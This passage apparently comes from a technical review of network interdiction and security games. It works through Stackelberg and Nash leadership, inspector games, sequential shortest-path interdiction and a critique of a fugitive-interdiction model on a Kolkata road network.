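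If the goods become more valuable, fewer of them arrive on average, because the interdictor has to attack more often to keep the operator from sending every time. Doubling p₁ to 12 leaves the operator's probability of sending at 1/2 but raises the interdictor's probability of attacking to 3/4, so the average delivery falls to 0.375 units.

### What a leader earns

Dahan and Amin analyse only simultaneous play, but their payoffs also determine what each player could earn by committing first. Suppose the operator credibly announces that it will send the three units with probability 0.49. Attacking the cut would then gain the interdictor 6 × 0.49 = 2.94 on average and cost 3, so the interdictor doesn't attack. Attacking fewer arcs isn't profitable either, because each arc carries an average of at most 0.49 of its capacity. The operator earns 9 × 0.49 = 4.41. As the probability approaches 1/2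 from below, its payoff approaches 4.5.

The interdictor can also gain by leading. If it announces that it will attack the cut with probability 0.49, the operator earns 9 × 0.51 − 9 × 0.49 = 0.18 by sending three units, which is better than staying at home. The operator therefore sends every time, and the interdictor earns 3 × 0.49 = 1.47. The interdictor's payoff approaches 1.5 as the probability rises toward 1/2.

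| Who announces probabilities | Operator's payoff | Interdictor's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (simultaneous game) | 0 | 0 |
| Operator | Nearly 4.5 | 0 |
| Interdictor | Just above 0 | Nearly 1.5 |

Neither leader can do better than this. Suppose the operator leads and an average of S units still arrive after the interdictor's best reply. All of them cross the minimum cut, so attacking the rest of that cut as well would gain the interdictor 2S and cost it at most 3. These extra attacks would improve on its best reply if S were above 1.5, so S is at most 1.5. Each unit that arrives earns the operator at most 6 − 3 = 3.

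When the interdictor leads, the operator sends goods only if at least half of them arrive on average. It sends at most 3 units, so it loses at most 1.5 on average. Each lost unit is worth 2 to the interdictor and costs it at least 1 to stop, because the interdictor can't stop more flow than the capacity it pays to attack.

In general, an operator who leads can earn up to (p₁ − α)Θ/p₂, and an interdictor who leads can earn up to (p₂ − 1)(1 − α/p₁)Θ. Both limits are positive throughout the third case, so each player would rather lead than play simultaneously.

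The leader gains here by avoiding waste rather than by taking from the follower, who still earns about 0. An operator who leads no longer pays to transport goods that the interdictor destroys, and the interdictor no longer pays for attacks on an empty network.

As in the other games with divisible flow, only the interdictor needs secrecy. It has to hide which days it attacks, but the operator can openly send 0.49 units along each route every day and earn the same 4.41.

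### The equivalent zero-sum game

The flow game has the same Nash equilibria as a zero-sum game, which can make the order of moves look irrelevant. Dahan and colleagues write out the conversion for a more general version of the game. They divide each player's payoff by that player's value for a unit of flow, then add terms that depend only on what the other player does:

$$\tilde u=\frac{u_1}{p_1}+\frac{C_2(\mu)}{p_2},\qquad -\tilde u=\frac{u_2}{p_2}-F(x)+\frac{C_1(x)}{p_1}.$$

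Both equations define the same number,

$$\tilde u=F(x^{\mu})-\frac{C_1(x)}{p_1}+\frac{C_2(\mu)}{p_2}.$$

In the example, the operator's payoffs in the new game are:

| | Interdictor doesn't attack | Interdictor attacks the cut |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator sends 3 units** | 1.5 | 0 |
| **Operator sends nothing** | 0 | 1.5 |

This is the two-road game in another form. Each player chooses with probability 1/2, as before, and the value is 0.75.

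The conversion preserves Nash equilibria because a player who takes the other's strategy as given can ignore any term that only the other controls. For example, the operator's best reply to an attack probability of 0.3 doesn't depend on how much the interdictor is spending. But a leader can't take the follower's strategy as given, because the leader's announcement changes it.

Suppose the operator announces a probability of exactly 1/2. In the zero-sum game it earns 0.75 whether or not the interdictor attacks, but in the original game it earns 4.5 if the interdictor stays away and −4.5 if the interdictor attacks. This difference does not appear in the zero-sum game because the operator's payoff there includes a bonus whenever the interdictor spends money on an attack.

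### Leadership with mixed strategies

A leader who can announce probabilities has an advantage in other two-player games too. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) compares finite games with and without such a leader. The leader's equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which is a single number unless some of the game's payoffs coincide in special ways. As a set, these payoffs are at least as good for the leader as its Nash equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game.

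The leader's payoffs from moving first are also at least as good as its payoffs in any correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of moves at random and privately tells each player its own move, and neither player gains by disobeying. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) also covers leaders who can combine their choices in ways other than randomizing, such as an operator averaging two flows.

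Leaving aside ties among the follower's best responses, a leader does at least as well by committing first as it would in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. It can announce its strategy from that equilibrium, and the follower then has no reason to depart from its own part. The leader can also announce a different strategy if that would give it a better result.

Ties matter because the best announcement usually leaves the follower indifferent. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium settles them in the leader's favour. It has three conditions:

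- The leader commits to the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, taking the follower's replies into account.
- The follower makes a best reply to every strategy that the leader might announce.
- If the follower has several best replies, it picks the one that is best for the leader.

In the flow example, the operator's strong Stackelberg strategy is to send with probability exactly 1/2, and the interdictor breaks the tie in the operator's favour by not attacking. The operator can avoid relying on this tie-break, with little loss of payoff, by lowering the probability to 0.499. The interdictor then strictly prefers not to attack, and the operator still earns 4.491.

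A weak Stackelberg equilibrium instead assumes that the follower breaks ties against the leader. Such an equilibrium may not exist, although the assumption may seem more natural for an enemy. The operator would earn −4.5 by announcing a probability of exactly 1/2, but at any lower probability it could earn slightly more by moving closer to 1/2, so no announced probability would be best.

The leader also has to follow the strategy it announced. Once the interdictor has stopped attacking, the operator could earn 9 instead of 4.41 by sending three units every time. If the interdictor expects this, it will attack, and the players will return to the simultaneous game. As in Bagwell's example of the two firms, the leader's advantage depends on the follower learning what the leader has actually done.

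Instead of promising to send one exact flow, the operator can physically limit its own choices. If it fits pumps that can use only 49% of each pipe's capacity, it can no longer send the larger flows that would tempt it, and no attack is worthwhile whatever flow it then chooses.

Such partial commitments don't always help. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* studies a leader who can commit only to choosing an action from within a set, where the set must come from a given collection. If the sets divide the leader's actions into separate intervals, the leader's payoff lies between the simultaneous and Stackelberg payoffs. With other collections, the leader may get less than its lowest payoff in the simultaneous game.

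### Inspectors who announce their plans

Michael Maschler proposed in 1966 that an inspector checking compliance with an agreement should announce a mixed strategy. Later writers call this inspector leadership. The announcement helps the inspector by deterring violations, which is possible only if the inspected player can choose to comply.

Suppose a smuggler can travel along a single road or stay at home. A patrol on the road always catches the smuggler but costs the interdictor 1. A successful trip costs the interdictor 10, and an interception costs it 5 including the patrol, since the arrest may be violent. The payoffs, with the smuggler's first, are:

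| | No patrol | Patrol |
|---|---|---|
| **Smuggler stays at home** | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| **Smuggler travels** | 1, −10 | −4, −5 |

In the simultaneous game, the interdictor patrols with probability 1/5 and the smuggler travels with probability 1/6. The interdictor loses 10/6, or about 1.67, on average. If it instead announces a patrol probability just above 1/5, the smuggler stays at home and the interdictor loses only about 0.2, the cost of the patrols. Some smuggling has to continue in the simultaneous game because the interdictor would stop patrolling if it expected none.

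An announcement doesn't help every inspector. Dahan and Amin (2016) note in *Security Games in Network Flow Problems* that their flow game on a single arc is strategically equivalent to a model by Avenhaus and Canty, in which a subway passenger decides whether to pay and the transit authority decides whether to inspect.

Suppose a ticket costs $3, a passenger caught without one pays $60 instead, and an inspection costs the authority $6. In the simultaneous game, the authority inspects with probability 1/20, the passenger evades the fare with probability 1/10, and the authority earns $2.70 a trip. If the authority announces an inspection probability just above 1/20, the passenger always pays. The authority then collects $3 in fares and spends about $0.30 on inspections, so it again earns about $2.70 a trip.

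The announcement ends fare evasion without raising any money, because the authority receives whatever the passenger pays. For any given inspection probability, the passenger's cheapest choice therefore earns the authority the least. A leader gains nothing on average from moving first when the follower's best replies are always the worst ones for the leader. By contrast, the smuggler's best reply to frequent patrols is to stay at home, which is good for both players.

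### A sender and a costly attacker

*Solving Non-Zero Sum Multiagent Network Flow Security Games with Attack Costs* (Okamoto, Hazon and Sycara, 2012) studies a network game in which only one player gains by leading. The operator, called the sender, routes a fixed amount of flow, and the interdictor, called the adversary, chooses up to k attacks. Each attack harms the flow on certain arcs without stopping it, as when a convoy fights its way through an ambush. The sender tries to minimize the harm, while the adversary tries to maximize the harm minus the cost of its attacks.

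In one example, a sender splits one unit of flow between a top path and a bottom path, and an adversary can attack one of the paths. An attack does 102 units of harm per unit of flow on the top path and 3 on the bottom. If attacks are free, the sender puts only 3/105 of its flow on the top path. But if attacking the top path costs the adversary 100, the sender puts 103/105 there.

| | Harm to the sender | Adversary's cost | Adversary's net gain |
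|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the top path | 100.06 | 100 | 0.06 |
| Attack on the bottom path | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |

In the simultaneous equilibrium, the adversary is indifferent between the two attacks, but the sender prefers an attack on the bottom path. The adversary attacks the top path with probability 3/105, and the average harm is 306/105, or about 2.91. If the sender instead announces its flow and moves a tiny amount from the top path to the bottom, the adversary strictly prefers to attack the bottom, and the harm falls to about 6/105, or 0.06.

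Only the sender can use the attack costs to gain by leading, although they enter only the adversary's payoff. For any attack probabilities the adversary announces, the sender minimizes the harm and so also minimizes the adversary's payoff.

The sender may also not know how many attacks the adversary can make. If the adversary can make two attacks rather than one, the equilibrium share on the top path falls from 103/105 to 100/102, a change of less than 0.06 percentage points. A sender who keeps to 103/105 suffers about 100 units of harm, because both attacks are now worthwhile for the adversary, while the correct equilibrium limits the average harm to 3. An announced share of 98% would work whether the adversary can make one attack or two. Attacking the top path would do 99.96 units of harm and cost 100, so the adversary would attack only the bottom path, doing 0.06 units of harm.

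Okamoto and colleagues object to strong Stackelberg equilibrium because a sender can't always break ties by adjusting its flow. Suppose the only path has two arcs. Attacking the first does 5 units of harm and costs the adversary 3, while attacking the second does 3 and costs 1. Both attacks net the adversary 2, and the sender has no other path to move flow to. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the adversary attacks the second arc and does 3 units of harm, but it could just as well attack the first and do 5.

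Their alternative starts from a Nash equilibrium flow and adds very small amounts of flow to steer the adversary towards less harmful attacks. Where the network does not allow this, they assume the adversary makes the most harmful choice. The calculation takes polynomial time, but the result is only locally optimal because it depends on the starting flow.

### When leader and Nash strategies coincide

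The sender in the two-path example gains almost all of its advantage without changing its strategy much. The operator in the flow game likewise sends with probability 1/2 in equilibrium and just under 1/2 as leader. This similarity helps a planner who doesn't know whether the other side is watching.

In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk and colleagues find conditions under which such a planner needs only one strategy. Their defender assigns guards to targets, much as an interdictor places patrols, and their attacker picks one target, as a smuggler picks a road. Guarding the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the two can value targets differently.

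They prove that any defender strategy in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium strategy if a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. They call this condition "subsets of schedules are schedules". They also prove that any of the defender's Nash equilibrium strategies forms an equilibrium with any of the attacker's, so the defender can't pick the wrong one.

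The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender's best strategy to announce gave the attacker more than the minimum the defender could hold it to. The defender could then take the strategy that holds the attacker to that minimum and remove just enough protection from the attacker's favourite targets to keep them its favourites. Those targets would still have more protection than under the original strategy, so the original can't have been the best one to announce. The defender can remove protection from some targets and not others only if guards can cover part of a group.

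Police checkpoints at Los Angeles airport meet the condition because each covers a single target, but air marshals don't because they must fly complete tours. The following example shows what can go wrong when the condition fails. A single guard team can cover either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4.

| Target | Defender's payoff, guarded / unguarded | Attacker's payoff, guarded / unguarded |
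|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 9 | 2 / 5 |
| 2 | −2 / −3 | 3 / 4 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

The attacker never chooses target 3 or 4, so in the simultaneous game the defender keeps its team on targets 1 and 2. The attacker prefers target 2 when both are guarded, and the defender gets −2. If the defender moved first, it would announce that its team guards targets 1 and 2 half the time and targets 3 and 4 the other half. The attacker would then get 3.5 from either target 1 or target 2, and if it broke the tie in the defender's favour by attacking target 1, the defender would get 9.5. The time spent on targets 3 and 4 prevents no attacks there, but it makes target 1 as attractive to the attacker as target 2.

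If the team could also guard target 2 alone, it could cover target 2 all the time and target 1 two-thirds of the time. That would be both the best strategy to announce and an equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game.

When the attacker can hit several targets at once, the two strategies can differ even if each guard covers only one target. In another of their examples, one guard faces two attacks on three targets. The attacker always hits target 1, and guarding it reduces the defender's loss by 2. If the attacker hits target 2, the defender loses 10 there without a guard and 9 with one. In the simultaneous game, the guard stays at target 1, the attacker also hits target 2, and the defender loses a total of 10. A defender who moves first would guard target 2 half the time, which is just enough to make the attacker choose target 3 for the second attack, and would lose only 2.

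In tests on random games, Korzhyk and colleagues found that the leader's strategy was almost always also a Nash strategy when the attacker could hit only one target, even if guards had restricted schedules. When the attacker could hit several targets, it was not a Nash strategy in a relatively large number of games. A planner who is unsure whether the attacker will observe the defender's strategy should therefore worry more about multiple attacks than about restricted schedules.

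### Equilibria on general networks

The simple formulas for the flow game depend on the assumption about transport costs. In Dahan and Amin's example network, the maximum flow uses two paths that each cost 4 per unit, while a third path costs 3. If a delivered unit is worth 3.5, the first two paths lose money, so the operator uses only the third. The interdictor then attacks an arc on that path that belongs to no minimum cut.

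Dahan and colleagues remove this assumption and let the cost of attacking an arc differ from its capacity. They consider networks without loops. Write $c_a$ for the capacity of arc a and $d_a$ for the cost of attacking it. The interdictor gains by attacking the arc if its average flow exceeds $d_a/p_2$. The operator's equilibrium flow therefore solves

$$\max_f\;F(f)-\frac{C_1(f)}{p_1}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad f_a\le\min\!\left\{c_a,\frac{d_a}{p_2}\right\}\text{ on every arc }a .$$

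This is a minimum-cost circulation problem. An extra arc carries the flow from the destination back to the start and earns a reward of 1 per unit. Standard algorithms find the most profitable circulation in polynomial time.

In the dual problem, the variable for the limit $d_a/p_2$ is the probability that the interdictor attacks arc a. The variable for the capacity $c_a$ measures how much the operator would gain from more capacity on an arc that is too expensive for the interdictor to attack. The operator's payoff comes entirely from such arcs, and the interdictor's payoff is always 0.

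Suppose two parallel pipes can each carry 3 units at a transport cost of 3 per unit. Each unit of flow is again worth 6 to the operator and 2 to the interdictor. Attacking the first pipe costs 3, and attacking the second costs 10. The limits are 1.5 units on the first pipe and 3 on the second, so the operator sends 4.5 units. The interdictor attacks the first pipe half the time and never attacks the second. The operator breaks even on the first pipe and earns 9 on the second.

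The interdictor still has to turn the probabilities for single arcs into a plan for attacking sets of arcs. If two arcs on the same path each have an attack probability of 1/2, independent coin tosses break the path only three-quarters of the time, because they sometimes select both arcs and sometimes neither. Using one toss to choose between the two arcs breaks the path every time. On a large network, the interdictor has to coordinate attacks in this way across many overlapping paths at once.

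Dahan and colleagues solve this with an algorithm that follows the order of the arcs along the paths. A path is tight if the attack probabilities on its arcs add up to exactly its required chance of interruption, so no attack may hit it twice. The algorithm groups the arcs that have no other remaining arc before them on a tight path. It gives this group the largest probability that the arcs and paths allow, subtracts that probability from each arc in the group, and repeats. Any remaining probability goes to not attacking. Shortest-path calculations identify the tight paths without listing them all, so the method takes polynomial time.

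The first step also gives the most that an operator can earn by leading, and the argument is like the one for the three-unit example. After the interdictor's best reply, the surviving flow on each arc can't exceed $d_a/p_2$, or the interdictor would gain by attacking that arc too. The surviving flow therefore meets the limits in the circulation problem, so the operator can earn at most p₁ times the problem's optimal value. The operator can get arbitrarily close to this bound by announcing a flow slightly below the optimal one. With the two pipes, the bound is 6 × 2.25 = 13.5. The extra 4.5 comes from the first pipe, which the interdictor no longer attacks.

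## Moves made step by step along the route

In most of the games described so far, each player chooses once. "Sequential" can also describe a game in which the players act several times while the operator travels and learn something between moves. For example, the interdictor may hold its patrol back until it knows which way the truck is heading, and the operator may change route after meeting a roadblock.

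### Two branches

Suppose the road out of the start forks into two branches that nobody can inspect. Each branch leads to two arcs that run to the destination, and each of these four arcs has a detection probability of 1/2. The interdictor has one inspection, which the operator can't see.

If the interdictor sees nothing, it has to guess among four arcs. Each has a capacity of 2 in Washburn and Wood's method, so the maximum flow is 8 and the detection probability is 1/8. If a lookout at the fork reports the branch before the patrol sets off, only two arcs remain and the probability rises to 1/4. If the interdictor sees the whole path, the probability is 1/2.

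With these equal branches, the operator can choose evenly at every turn whatever the interdictor sees. Unequal branches are different. Suppose the left branch leads to three arcs with p = 1/2, and the right branch to a single arc with p = 1/4:

| What the interdictor sees before inspecting | Equal branches | Unequal branches | Operator's choice with unequal branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/8 | 1/10 | Left on 3/5 of trips, right on 2/5 |
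| The branch | 1/4 | 1/6 | Always left |
| The whole path | 1/2 | 1/4 | Always right |

Working backwards gives the middle row. Once the interdictor knows the branch, the players face a simultaneous game on that branch, with a value of 1/6 on the left and 1/4 on the right. The operator can work out both values at the fork, so it goes left, where it can still hide among three arcs. If the interdictor will see the whole path, the number of arcs no longer protects the operator, and it prefers the path where inspections most often fail.

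### Taking turns

Waiting can help the interdictor even when its patrols are visible. With two visible patrols on the equal branches, an interdictor that places them in advance never catches the operator. If it waits until the operator has chosen a branch, it can cover both arcs there and catch the operator half the time.

Sefair and Smith (2016), in *Dynamic shortest-path interdiction*, study a game in which the interdictor may raise the travel cost of some arcs each time the operator reaches a junction, up to a fixed number of arcs over the whole trip. The operator sees which costs the interdictor has raised, knows how many interdictions remain, and moves along one arc. The players repeat this until the operator reaches the destination. Neither needs to randomise, because each sees everything the other has done.

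*Mathematical Approaches to WMD Defense and Vulnerability Assessments of Dynamic Networks* (Smith, 2016) gives an example with two interdictions. The trip costs 8 if the interdictor has to use both before the operator leaves, 13 if the operator has to commit to a path first, and 10 if they take turns.

When the interdictor and operator take turns, the interdictor does nothing until the operator reaches junction 1, then raises the cost of the direct arc to the destination from 4 to 12. The operator moves to junction 3, and the interdictor raises the cost of the last arc from there too. The operator then turns back to junction 1 and reaches the destination through junction 2. The detour to junction 3 makes the interdictor use up an interdiction. Going straight to junction 2 would have been a mistake, because the interdictor would still have had that interdiction to use there.

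When the players take turns, the operator's cost always lies between its costs in the other two games or equals one of them. The interdictor can spend its whole budget at the start, so it does at least as well as when it has to go first. The operator can follow the path it would have committed to, so it does at least as well as when it has to fix its path in advance.

The interdictor also never needs to act on an arc before the operator reaches the junction where that arc begins. Acting earlier only gives the operator more time to avoid the arc.

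#### Solving the game backwards

If the network has no loops, the players can solve the game from the destination back to the start. Let v(k, i) be the remaining travel cost when the operator is at junction i and the interdictor has k interdictions left. Then

$$v(k,i)=\max_{|S|\le k}\;\min_{j}\;\big[c_{ij}(S)+v(k-|S|,\,j)\big],$$

where S is the set of arcs out of i that the interdictor acts on now, and $c_{ij}(S)$ is the cost of moving to j, including any increase. The cost from the destination is 0.

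Take the port example with the same travel times as before: two hours from the port to X, four from the port to Y, one from X to Y, and then five from X or three from Y to the city. The interdictor can again add four hours on each of two roads. The remaining times in hours are:

| Delays left | From Y | From X | From the port |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 11 |

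When the smuggler is at X and the interdictor has one delay left, the interdictor should keep it. The smuggler expects a delay on the road out of Y, which would make the route through Y take eight hours, so the smuggler takes the direct road, which takes five hours. If the interdictor used its delay on the direct road, the smuggler could go through Y in four hours.

With two delays at the port, the interdictor should slow the road to X and save the other delay. Either first move then leads to an 11-hour trip. The interdictor could also force 11 hours by choosing both roads in advance, so in this network it gains nothing by waiting. A smuggler who had to commit to a path first would need 14 hours.

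If the interdictor is going to act on m arcs at a junction, it should pick the m that begin the operator's shortest routes onward, so it doesn't have to try every set of arcs. Sefair and Smith use this rule to solve the game in polynomial time on networks without loops.

#### Networks with loops

Loops make the game harder because the operator can return to a junction where some arcs are already more expensive. The players must then track which arcs the interdictor has acted on as well as how many.

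Sefair and Smith's exact method starts with the sets of arcs that use the whole budget, for which the operator only has to find a shortest path. It then moves to sets with one fewer arc, and so on down to the empty set. For each set, it works outwards from the destination and assigns each junction the larger of the cost if the interdictor acts now and the cost if the interdictor waits. Smith notes that this takes polynomial time if the number of interdictions is fixed. An earlier version of the game, by Khachiyan and colleagues in 2008, is easy to solve for any number of interdictions because the interdictor has a separate budget at each junction instead of one for the whole trip.

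For larger problems, Sefair and Smith calculate lower and upper bounds on the true cost. The lower bound assumes that each cost increase lasts only for the operator's next move, so the players again need to count only the remaining interdictions. The upper bound comes from deleting arcs until no loops remain, which restricts the operator. It can't be exact in Smith's example, because the operator's best route there passes through junction 1 twice.

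A third bound comes from making the interdictor reveal some of its interdictions before the trip. The interdictor never does worse by revealing fewer. In Smith's example, revealing the best pair of arcs to interdict in advance gives a value of 8, revealing only one arc of that pair gives a value between 8 and 10, and revealing neither gives 10.

### Learning from earlier trips

An interdictor that can't react during a trip may still learn from it for the next one. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (Ketkov and Prokopyev, 2018) studies an interdictor that starts with an incomplete map. In each round, it blocks up to k of the arcs it knows about, and the blocks last only for that round. The operator sees the blocks and takes a path around them. The interdictor then adds that path's arcs and their costs to its map.

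The interdictor is greedy, meaning it always chooses the blocks that would most lengthen the shortest path on its current map. Borrero and colleagues had shown that if the operator always takes the shortest open path, such an interdictor eventually does as well as one that knows the whole network. Ketkov and Prokopyev ask whether the operator can do better by planning ahead.

In one of their examples, the interdictor starts with an empty map and can block two arcs. The operator has to make two trips and has four ways to go:

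- through U and then V, at a cost of 3
- through U alone, at a cost of 4
- through V alone, at a cost of 4
- by a separate road, at a cost of, say, 20.

If the operator takes the shortest path on the first trip, the interdictor learns of both the road from the start to U and the road from V to the destination. The interdictor then blocks these two roads, which closes all three short paths, so the second trip has length 20 and the total is 23. If the operator instead goes through U alone and then V alone, the interdictor learns nothing about the second trip from the first, and the total is 8. The first trip is one unit longer, but the second is 16 units shorter.

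This comparison assumes that the interdictor picks the most harmful blocks whenever several look equally good on its map. To do that, it would need to know about roads it hasn't discovered. After seeing the path through U and V, an interdictor without that knowledge has no reason to prefer one pair of the path's three arcs to another. If it picks a pair at random, the second trip costs 4, 4 or 20, and the average total is about 12.3. Planning ahead is still better here, but it would not be if the separate road cost less than 7.

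Ketkov and Prokopyev prove that always taking the shortest open path is optimal when there is one block, two trips and an empty map. All paths shorter than the one taken on the second trip must share an arc, because a single block closes them all. An operator who tried to use two of these shorter paths would reveal the shared arc on the first trip and find it blocked on the second.

With more blocks, a better plan may exist, but both of its paths must share arcs with the shortest path, because a path that shares none would still be open after the operator used the shortest one. Finding the best plan for two trips is NP-hard even when the interdictor's problem is easy.

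Ketkov and Prokopyev therefore tested a method that looks only two trips ahead. On random networks with ten layers of junctions, they compared its total cost over ten trips with that of always taking the shortest open path:

| Arcs blocked per trip | Planning ahead cheaper | Same cost | Planning ahead dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 94.4% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 44.2% | 34.0% | 21.8% |
| 10 | 61.8% | 14.3% | 23.9% |

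When the interdictor has more blocks, it can use more of what each trip reveals, so planning ahead matters more. The results changed little when the interdictor observed new costs with errors of up to 20%. The percentages show how often planning ahead lowered costs, but not by how much. They also apply only to an interdictor that never suspects the operator of choosing paths to mislead it.

### An escape through Kolkata

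*MLN-EIGS*, from September 2026, also describes its game as dynamic, but neither side reacts to the other during the chase. The police know where the crime took place and randomly draw a complete schedule of which junctions each unit will occupy and when. The fugitive knows each schedule's probability and picks a complete route to an exit. The police catch the fugitive if a unit is at the same junction at the same time. A sighting partway through the chase would change the game in the same way as the lookout at the fork.

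The model represents time by making a copy of the road map for each time step. A road that takes three minutes to travel leads from a junction on one copy to the next junction on the copy for three minutes later. A route through these copies specifies where the fugitive is and when.

Let P(n, t) be the probability that the police have a unit at junction n at time t. The model gives the fugitive's probability of escape along route A as

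$$\prod_{(n,t)\in A}\big(1-P(n,t)\big).$$

Taking logarithms turns the best route into a shortest path, as in the observed-path game with several inspections.

The product formula assumes that encounters at different places and times are independent, which they generally aren't when the police draw one plan for the whole chase. If the police toss a coin to choose which of two junctions on the fugitive's route to guard, as with the two arcs in the flow game, they always catch the fugitive, but the formula gives a probability of only 3/4. If they toss a coin to choose between guarding both junctions and guarding neither, they catch the fugitive with probability 1/2, but the formula still gives 3/4.

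Like Nehme's exact method for detectors, this one builds a short list of plans by adding new replies, but it does so for both sides. Finding the fugitive's reply is easy under the independence assumption. For the police, the method gives each listed escape route a colour and sends a unit to the nearest place with a colour it hasn't yet covered. Deciding whether one patrol can cover all the colours in time is NP-complete, and this shortcut is not guaranteed to come close to the best reply.

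The tests placed four police units and two exits on a map of central Kolkata with 461 junctions and 1,020 one-way road links. The benchmark found exact replies with mixed-integer programs from *Optimal Escape Interdiction on Transportation Networks* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2017). In 13 of the 25 cases, the fugitive couldn't reach an exit in time, so the benchmark stopped. *MLN-EIGS* still lists capture probabilities of 0.396 to 0.907 for these cases, which are hard to interpret when the fugitive has no route to choose.

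The two methods gave the same capture probability in seven of the other 12 cases. In the remaining five, the benchmark caught the fugitive with certainty, while the new method gave probabilities between 0.615 and 0.914. The new method took 0.3 to 3.2 seconds, compared with 2.2 to 15.1 for the benchmark.

Two of the five disagreements are doubtful. Each has the same inputs as another case in which the new method gave a capture probability of 1. The run times also match to the thousandth of a second, so one result in each pair is probably a mistake. Even without these two disagreements, another case has a gap of 0.362, which is large for a method that *MLN-EIGS* describes as closely matching the exact one.

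### What the Stackelberg label adds

The Stackelberg game in *MLN-EIGS* is equivalent to a zero-sum game, because the probabilities of capture and escape add up to 1. The paper presents the game as more realistic than a zero-sum one because the police commit first, but a game can be both Stackelberg and zero-sum. The police reveal only the probabilities of their actions, so by the minimax theorem they can guarantee the same capture probability whether or not the fugitive knows those probabilities.

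Iwashita, Ohori and colleagues (2016) make this point in *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games with Cut-Based Graph Contraction* about a similar game, in which police guard roads against an attacker heading for a target. The game is zero-sum, so its optimal solution is both a Nash equilibrium and a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, and the tie-breaking rule makes no difference.

The minimax theorem applies to true averages over the plans that the police might draw, while the product formula approximates those averages by assuming independence. If the formula gives a different value, the difference comes from the approximation and not from moving first.

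The label does affect the form of the answer. The method returns probabilities for the police but only one route for the fugitive. That route is a best reply to the police's probabilities, but the two need not form a Nash equilibrium, as with the smuggler's daily drive over the bridge.

Leading could change the result if the police cared about something besides capture, such as injuries to bystanders. Conitzer calls the leader's strategies a refinement of the Nash strategies in games that meet Korzhyk and colleagues' condition on guards. But a police car can't skip the junctions it drives through, so that result doesn't automatically extend to chases.
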